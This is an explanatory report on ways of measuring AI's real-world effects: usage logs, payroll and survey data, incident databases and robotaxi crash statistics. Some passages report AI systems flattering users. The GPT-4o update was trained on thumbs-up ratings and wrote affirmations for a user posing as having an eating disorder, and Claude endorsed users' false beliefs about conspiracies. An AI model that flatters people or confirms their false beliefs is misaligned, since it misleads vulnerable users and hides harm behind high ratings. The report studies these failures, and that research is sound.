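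The sample leaves out business accounts, deleted conversations, people who weren't logged in, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, and anyone who gave their age as under 18. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 10% of messages, but the study provides very little evidence about schoolchildren, who were the subjects of many of the worrying results about learning. The share of messages asking for technical help fell from 12% to about 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to tools outside ChatGPT, which the study doesn't cover.

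OpenAI now publishes a regularly updated successor called Signals. *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers messages up to September. It excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it probably under-represents business and technical use, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) added figures by country. Worldwide, people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task or create something at work as outside it, and images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

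### Conversations that could lead people astray

Counting topics does not show whether a conversation was good for the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of one kind of harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

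Someone's real values seldom appear in a transcript, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion: Claude could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person and relying on its verdict.
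- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions or actions. Some people sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them and came straight back for the next one.

A small model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. Reality distortion potential was the kind most often rated severe, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two kinds fell between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

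The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of traffic. An overall average therefore understates the problem for people seeking personal advice.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found evidence of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships because of false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, since most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't tell the chatbot.

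That isn't certain, because the classifier can also err in the other direction. With events this rare, a few false alarms can greatly inflate the measured rate. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that error alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the figure for severe reality distortion potential.

The validation test was also lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all but those that humans rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The study is better evidence that these patterns occur, and that they cluster in personal conversations, than it is of their exact frequency.

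The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of those users had already expressed regret. A company that relies on thumbs-ups may therefore miss harms that users haven't yet recognised.

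These ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers, since nobody showed the same users an alternative. Cheng and colleagues did compare alternatives in their experiments, and participants also rated flattering advice higher. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses but support similar conclusions.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have removed many ordinary complaints, such as those about broken code, which would raise the share of rated conversations that are personal. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using the records.

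### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after relying too heavily on ratings of this kind. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which taught the model to give answers people approved of. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

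The company ran four kinds of checks before a launch: automated tests of abilities and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. Results looked good in the automated tests and in the user trial, which tracked ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

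The only warning came from the experts, who suspected a problem during what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about flattery. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process.

The update went out to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In one exchange that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI was convinced something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring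 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company said it would act on qualitative warnings, add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, offer an optional early testing phase for users who want to give feedback, and announce even subtle updates. These were sensible promises, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company listens to testers' hunches.

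Usage records helped end this failure, but they had also helped cause it, because ratings rewarded flattery in both training and the trial. OpenAI might have caught the problem earlier if it had asked users in the trial whether ChatGPT ever disagreed with them, as well as whether they liked it.

### Strengths and gaps

One of the main advantages of usage records is speed, as the quick reversal of the GPT-4o update showed. Another is that the records are large enough to reveal rare events. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, 1.5 million conversations would include about 1,140 with severe reality distortion potential. A trial in which 1,000 people had ten conversations each would include about eight, assuming its volunteers behaved like ordinary users.

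A search for general patterns can miss a harm that happens only once. Clio protects privacy by discarding groups below a minimum size, which may also discard a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that Clio can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

The largest gap in usage records is what happens after the conversation ends. A log can contain an essay that Claude wrote for a student, but not the student's exam result. It can contain advice to leave a partner, but not what the user did or how they felt a year later. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person from one chat to the next. The linked Anthropic survey covers a little more of this, but it relies on self-reports.

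The records also leave out people who don't use the product, including those who receive AI-written messages. This makes it hard to measure spillovers or set a baseline. A company's logs start with a user's first message, so they don't cover that person's life before AI.

If someone uses ChatGPT for advice and Claude for programming, each company's records show only part of their AI use. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and those conversations need never reach any AI company. A harm could seem to decline in every company's records because the people most affected had moved to another product or to a private model.

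### Companies that report on themselves

A company that holds the data also chooses which results to publish. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economics blog post, notes that OpenAI's researchers had privileged access to user data. Tamkin and colleagues say that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, even when that would serve the public interest.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. It describes the growth in use as showing "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". More messages may mean that people find ChatGPT useful, but growing dependence would produce the same increase. Measuring benefit would require information about how those people were doing.

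Companies sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them. Two of the four people who wrote the disempowerment study worked at Anthropic, and the study is about Claude, Anthropic's own product. Findings like these deserve more trust than flattering ones because the company had less reason to want them. But the study gives its main results as percentages and illustrates their scale with an imaginary chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, so readers can't work out how many Claude users were affected.

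The main reply to the critics is that only the companies can currently see this data. Tamkin and colleagues argue that Clio offers insights that are "difficult or impossible to obtain through other means". Outsiders can study only small samples, such as the 47,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations that the Washington Post found in the Internet Archive and analysed for an investigation described in *ChatGPT usage*. Those conversations are a tiny fraction of what people send to ChatGPT in a single day, and they are probably unusual.

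This is a good reason to use what companies publish, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice of questions to them. Outside researchers with secure access could study other questions. Sharma and colleagues have released their prompts and rating scales so that other companies can make the same measurements. A common method would make the results easier to compare, if those companies use it and publish what they find.

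## Surveys, official statistics and other population data

Payroll records, tax registers and national surveys record outcomes that chat logs don't, such as whether somebody has a job and what it pays. They also cover people who don't use AI, so they can pick up its effects on non-users. For example, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

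These data are slow to appear and rarely show what caused a change. The Danish paper came out in March 2026, but its pay records ended in December 2024 and its company accounts in 2022. AI spread just after interest rates rose and remote work became common, and while students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted were looking for their first jobs. Any of these could have affected hiring.

Employment is the best-studied case. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment (Fortune, 2026). But an overall rate can hide large changes in a small group, and researchers disagree about whether AI is already making it harder for young people to find work.

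### Young workers in American payroll data

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far AI could take over an occupation's tasks, and tracked employment in each group by age.

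Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in the data up to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

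Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by 4%. There can still be a large gap for young workers, because they make up less than 10% of the sample and only 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among those workers comes to about 1% of all jobs in the sample. The shortfall may not raise the unemployment rate either, since a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a café isn't unemployed.

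The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost their jobs. Departure rates fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and share awards, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not estimate AI's causal effect. But they test several rival explanations, mostly by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. Young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. This gap barely changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or when they leave out computer occupations.

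Adjusting for education cuts it in half, to 9 points. In a version of the sample that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment cuts it from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. One interpretation is that something else, such as disrupted schooling, hurt graduates and its effect is being mistaken for AI's. The other is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, so graduates' jobs are the ones it affects, and adjusting for education removes part of its real effect. We can't tell from the data which interpretation is right.

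The baseline is also a problem, because exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic. By mid-2020 their relative position was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, so part of the later fall was a return to normal. But they were back at the old level by November 2022 and then fell about another 17 points, which the end of the pandemic boom alone doesn't explain.

The most serious doubt is about the size of the gap between the most and least exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 is only 2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, while in the payroll data it is 13 points. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may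 explain some of the difference. The payroll sample also has few very small firms, so it could miss young people who found work in them.

All this makes the 19% figure a poor guide to the whole American economy. The evidence that young people lost ground in white-collar industries is much stronger, because two independent sources show it.

### Danish workers with and without chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024 about whether they use AI. The surveys covered 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey. Statistics Denmark could link each answer to official records, so the researchers also knew each respondent's monthly pay and hours.

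They then used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in an outcome for people who adopted chatbots and subtracts the change for similar people who didn't:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers compared changes in pay instead of levels, they found an effect close to zero and could rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. FlowingData (2025) gives the limit in the paper's first version as 1%, so the revised result is slightly less precise but otherwise the same.

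Pay didn't change even for people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they used the saved time for other work. Some of that work was new, and about 35% of the new AI-related tasks people described involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. A manager who judged AI by the hours staff say it saves would therefore expect a gain that had not appeared in pay after two years. AI may still benefit the employer or its customers, but the study had no company accounts recent enough to check.

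Total hours and the share of early-career workers changed no differently in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in those that didn't.

By December 2024, Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. The users who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People often change occupation because they have found better pay, so AI can't account for all of the difference.

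### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The conflicting results have less to do with the country than the headlines suggest. Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among early-career workers in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development and customer support, but they did not find a larger fall at workplaces that had adopted AI.

The exposure measure can't explain much of the difference either, since both studies start from ratings by the same research team. Dates matter more, because the Danish data stop in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. But the American gap was already about 13 points in 2024, so the extra 18 months of American data don't account for the whole difference.

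Most of it comes from whom each study compares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces within exposed occupations. Different causes would produce different results from the two comparisons:

| If junior hiring fell because... | Exposed v. less exposed occupations | Adopting v. other workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| firms that adopted AI needed fewer juniors | Gap | Gap |
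| all firms in exposed occupations held back, expecting AI to do the work | Gap | No gap |
| something else, such as remote work, hurt juniors in desk jobs | Gap | No gap |

A gap appeared in the first comparison but not in the second. Together, these results are evidence against the idea that firms that had adopted AI were replacing junior workers on a large scale by the end of 2024. They can't distinguish a market-wide reaction to AI from a cause unrelated to it.

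Humlum and Vestergaard argue that market-wide effects were small. Of the non-users they surveyed, 99.5% said that AI had not affected their earnings, and the 11 occupations surveyed kept a steady 20% share of the country's pay and hours. These are reasonable checks on wages but weak ones on hiring. The survey covered only people who already had jobs in those occupations, so it excluded graduates who had not been hired.

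The Danish comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the comparison group included AI users. Even at workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work. The estimate for early-career jobs also does not rule out an effect. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the total fall of about 0.6 points in the early-career share of employment. They call that small, although it is nearly a quarter of the fall.

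Adding firms' actual use of AI to the American payroll data would be an obvious next step, but the researchers can't identify ADP's firms, so for now they can only compare places by AI use. The decline for young workers in exposed occupations was steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is consistent with AI causing the decline, but these states may differ from the rest in many other ways.

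### Exposure is a proxy too

The payroll records don't show whether AI is doing anyone's work, so exposure to AI is used as a proxy for its use, and use as a proxy for replacing people. In the main American analysis, GPT-4 rated exposure by judging how far a language model could take on each task in a government list of occupations.

People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Anthropic estimates that language models could, in theory, help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. It compared this with "observed exposure", a measure that draws on what people ask Claude to do at work. City AM's *Anthropic*, a news report on the study, puts actual use in those occupations at about a third of tasks. Using observed exposure, Anthropic found no significant rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations. It found a 14% drop in the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds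 start jobs in them, but this result was only marginally significant.

Researchers also make choices when they turn ratings into a list of "exposed" jobs. The Danish study counts legal professionals among its highly exposed occupations, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite lawyers as an example of desk workers with relatively low exposure.

The biggest weakness is that exposure to AI is correlated with other differences between occupations. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, graduates make up at most 35% of the workforce, so comparing the top and bottom fifths partly compares graduates' jobs with everyone else's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures and got similar results. This offers limited reassurance, because measures that all rate desk work highly will agree even if the real cause is some feature of desk work other than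 its exposure to AI.

A more telling test uses Anthropic's data on the share of each occupation's requests in which people hand a task over to Claude and the share in which they work through it with Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the share of tasks handed over. The share worked through together had no such link, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. It is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, although Claude classified the requests, and tasks that are easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to hand to a contractor abroad.

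### Call centres

Customer support is one of the occupations where people have most expected AI to replace workers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

Revelio, a workforce data company, also compares call-centre employment with other office and administrative work in middle-income countries. The two used to move together, but after ChatGPT came out, call-centre employment stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office jobs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out other changes in customer service, such as companies moving customers to apps and websites.

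Revelio's data also tracked people after they left, which usage records can't do. Of those who moved to other jobs in these countries, only 10.8% reached better-paid work such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures cover only people who found another job, so they may make leaving look better than it was. Revelio also relies heavily on online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers may not have or keep up to date.

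AI's effects on employment also differ by country. Fortune looked at why the AI boom had not displaced call-centre workers in India and the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to the magazine that AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. If so, AI could remove a job in Ohio and add one in Manila, and a global total would show no change.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

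Changes at a company that uses AI very heavily may show what other companies can expect. In October 2026 Anthropic published *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, by two of its economists and two outside researchers. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of technical staff from 21% to 14%.

Shares can mislead when a company is growing fast. Anthropic had tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. If its technical hiring had also tripled, the number of juniors it hired would not have changed, since 27 out of 100 and 27 out of 300 are the same number of people. Managers' reports are better evidence, with about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers saying they hired less because of AI. However, these reports come from only one company,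 whose staff build the tools they use.

Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that code commits per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. A commit is a batch of changes saved to a shared body of code. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and the amount of code rose sharply after adoption.

This is good evidence that agents now produce a great deal of Anthropic's code, but much weaker evidence about how much useful software the company gets. Commits have no fixed size, so if agents' commits are half the size of people's, a fivefold rise in commits means only two and a half times as much code. More code isn't always a sign of faster work, as the METR trial of experienced developers showed. Anthropic cautions in its report that more code isn't necessarily better code, and that AI was not the only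 cause of the increases.

Other counts at the company rose much less. Deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold, while hires per recruiter and invoices processed per accounts employee each rose 1.4-fold. A deal is closer to what a business wants than a commit is, because a customer has to agree to it. But deals per salesperson also depend on how many customers were already waiting to buy Claude.

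People also have to review the new code. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, and that time in meetings rose by a median of 20%. If human attention limits the work, faster coding will mostly lengthen the review queue. Testing this would require Anthropic to publish how often the new code fails, how long staff spend checking it, and how much of it customers use.

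### What surveys can and can't settle

Surveys can cover topics that payrolls and registers don't, such as friendship. A Gallup study reported in November 2026 covered 15- to 22-year-olds in 16 countries and found that those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The survey can't show whether AI made them lonely, lonely people turned to AI, or something else, such as moving to a new town, led to both.

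A link like this can appear even if AI friends have no effect on loneliness. Suppose 20 out of 100 young people are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely ones use an AI friend, compared with 20% of the others. There will be 24 users, 8 of whom are lonely, or a third. Among the 76 non-users, 12 are lonely, or about 16%. Users are about twice as likely to be lonely because lonely people are more likely to use an AI friend.

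Interviewing the same people several times would show which came first, but it would still not prove a cause. The four-week ChatGPT trial had the same problem. The survey is still useful for measuring how common AI friendship is among young people, including those who would never sign up for a trial.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the survey question's wording. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share answering yes rose from roughly one in ten to more than one in six. The increase reflected the broader question rather than a sudden change in how firms worked. McCrory (2026) reports in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that by August 2026 one in five American companies, and two in five in the information sector, used AI in at least one part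 of the business.

Surveys of workers give much higher numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies that put use among American workers at close to 50%. Both figures can be right, because most firms are small but employ a minority of workers. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with 10 staff each and 10 firms with 500. If all the large firms and 10 of the small ones use AI, only 20% of firms have adopted it, but they employ 86% of the workers.

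Employers may also not know what their staff are doing, as the Danish workplaces without a chatbot policy show. The measured rate of use also depends on how a survey defines "use". At those workplaces, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot for work, but only 7% used one every day. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, the figures were 93% and 28%. A government that wants to know whether AI is spreading should keep asking the same question. When it has to change the wording, it should run both versions side by side for a while.

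### Changes that appear only in the aggregate

Some effects of AI can't be seen in any one person, only across many people. AI-written text is one example. If a single scientific abstract contains the word "delves", nobody can tell whether a chatbot put it there, because people used the word before 2022. But scientific writing has changed if thousands more abstracts than usual contain it.

Kobak and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They took more than 15 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and used the years before ChatGPT to predict how often each word should appear. They based their estimate on the "excess vocabulary", the words that appeared far more often than predicted.

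This method gives a minimum estimate of AI use. If a set of words should appear in 10% of abstracts but appears in 23%, AI has probably touched at least 13% of them, and more if it also edited abstracts without using any of those words. The estimate could be too high if scientists have picked up the words from one another. It will also get less reliable over time, because authors now know to delete "delves" and newer models overuse different words. It doesn't measure whether AI was beneficial, for example by helping a researcher who writes in a second language produce a much clearer abstract.

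Unlike usage records, this method doesn't need any company's permission, because it works on public text. It also covers every chatbot at once, including models that people run on their own computers.

Loss of variety is a more worrying aggregate effect, because it can happen even when each person involved is better off. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked people to write very short stories. Some had no help, and others could get one or several story ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories with AI ideas were more similar to each other.

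Rating each story separately could not have revealed this similarity, which only shows when stories are compared. If a chatbot suggests the same good plot to 100 writers, each of them may get a higher mark, and a company that tracks the average mark will record an improvement. But an editor who receives all 100 stories is worse off, because they share one plot. Because the researchers randomly chose who got AI ideas, the experiment is good evidence that AI caused the similarity. It is less clear how far the result applies to novels or films, which people spend months on and discuss with many others.

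Something similar may be happening in science. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. One likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so it draws scientists towards established questions.

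The study can't show that AI caused all of this. Ambitious scientists with large budgets may be quicker to adopt new tools, and they would have published more anyway. Most of the papers predate chatbots, and the study counts older kinds of machine learning as AI. A narrower range isn't always bad, since a field can make faster progress when more people work on the same promising problem.

Still, a university that looked only at its own researchers would see longer publication lists and more citations, and would have good reason to encourage more AI use. Any harm would be in the questions that nobody studied, which don't appear in publication records. An AI company could compare its users' work with each other's, but it would also need work by people who don't use AI to know how varied the work would have been without it.

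## Reports of AI incidents

Population data show a harm only once it affects enough people to move an average. Incident databases collect single cases, such as a wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match or a robotaxi that drove into floodwater. One well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible, even one that nobody thought to test for, but it can't show how common that harm is. Counting the cases helps less with estimating this than one might expect.

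### How a case gets into a database

The AI Incident Database is a "crowd-sourced repository of media reports" (Booth, 2026). Anyone can submit a news story. Editors group stories about the same event and assign the event an incident ID number.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a second collection that is almost fully automatic. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. Language models then sort the events into incidents (where AI led to harm), hazards (where it plausibly could have) and everything else. The software attaches new articles to an event for four days, so a later article may become a separate event. The OECD doesn't check whether the stories are true. It is working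 on a way for people to submit cases directly, and it plans to add court rulings.

Both collections therefore depend on journalists noticing incidents. A fake video of a president is meant to attract attention, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video. If software scores a job application badly, the applicant may never learn that software was involved, and so would not know to tell a journalist.

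Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. In *AI Incident Roundup*, which reviews the cases added from May to July 2026, Atherton (2026) describes noticing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and then working backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The search was still worthwhile, because media outside the country had largely ignored these cases.

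Incidents also vary in how much harm they involve. A scam that used a fake picture of a missing puppy to get money out of a couple in Florida counted as one incident, and so did Discord's automated moderation reportedly banning more than 8,000 users by mistake.

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD monitor counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. These figures aren't comparable because editors compile the database, while the OECD monitor uses software that scans far more news.

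More recent figures are higher. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, as Atherton reported in an earlier roundup, and 148 from May to July. These figures count incidents by when they were added, not when they happened. One of the 148, a wrongful arrest in Maryland, dates from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years keep changing for this reason, so the figure of 362 isn't final.

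### The denominator problem

A rise from 233 to 362 looks like evidence that AI is getting more dangerous. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that such a rise is impossible to interpret without a denominator, the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred. The count depends on three things:

reports = occasions of use × harm rate × chance that a harm is reported

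Reports grew from 233 to 362, a factor of about 1.55. The change in the harm rate is that factor divided by the growth in use and by the growth in the chance that a harm is reported.

| Occasions of use | Chance that a harm is reported | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Unchanged | Fell by 22% |
| Rose by 30% | Unchanged | Rose by 20% |
| Rose by 30% | Rose by 30% | Fell by 8% |
| Doubled | Halved | Rose by 55% |

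All four rows fit the published counts equally well. AI could have become a fifth safer or half as dangerous again.

Usage figures are of limited help in estimating how often AI causes harm. The number of messages people sent to ChatGPT each day grew almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025. If all AI use had grown that fast and the chance of an incident being reported had stayed the same, the rate of harm per use would have fallen by more than 70%. But ChatGPT message counts don't measure the use of facial recognition or robotaxis, and a single scammer can send one deepfake to a million people.

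*AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation on the OECD monitor, tries to correct for news coverage and finds that incidents are increasing but that their share of all AI-related news events is stable. This is a reason to doubt that the count is rising because AI systems are becoming more dangerous. But the share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because the amount of AI news also depends on things like share prices and product launches.

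Even in a hospital, where staff already record injuries, it is unclear what to divide the number of injuries by to get a rate. Santoro suggests three candidates: every output of an AI system, every clinical decision that AI informed, and every patient visit in which AI was active. Suppose AI contributes to ten injuries in a year with a million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 20,000 visits. The rate is then one per 100,000 outputs, one per 5,000 decisions or one per 2,000 visits. Most hospital record systems don't flag AI-informed decisions, so at present nobody could calculate the rate per decision. None of the three rates would show that AI caused the injuries, because that requires a comparison with patients treated without AI.

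### Driverless cars, where both numbers exist

Driverless cars are the main exception. US federal regulators have required companies to report crashes since 2021, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026. Waymo puts its rate at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods it has published in peer-reviewed journals and crash data that anyone can download.

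The comparison group is everyone driving a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding freeways, weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo raised them to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage 74%.

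The comparison group includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so Waymo's lead over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the software keeps changing, so a car on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that it has driven most of its miles recently, and that splitting them by software version would leave too little data for each.

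The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made an independent check in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies were reporting minor crashes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers first had to make the crashes comparable. Of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated cars, they judged only 22% serious enough to include. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to the company's own figure.

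The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets are milder, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from where its cars drive.

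Even the independent check relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Crash counts without mileage can make Waymo look much less safe. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. The count doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are unusually dangerous or just do most of the driving.

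A fleet with a good crash rate can also have a serious safety problem. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so these events don't count toward an injury-crash rate, and Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways. But road workers were present, and Waymo's cars had done the same thing in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, says that a car may enter a freeway construction zone and "drive at speed".

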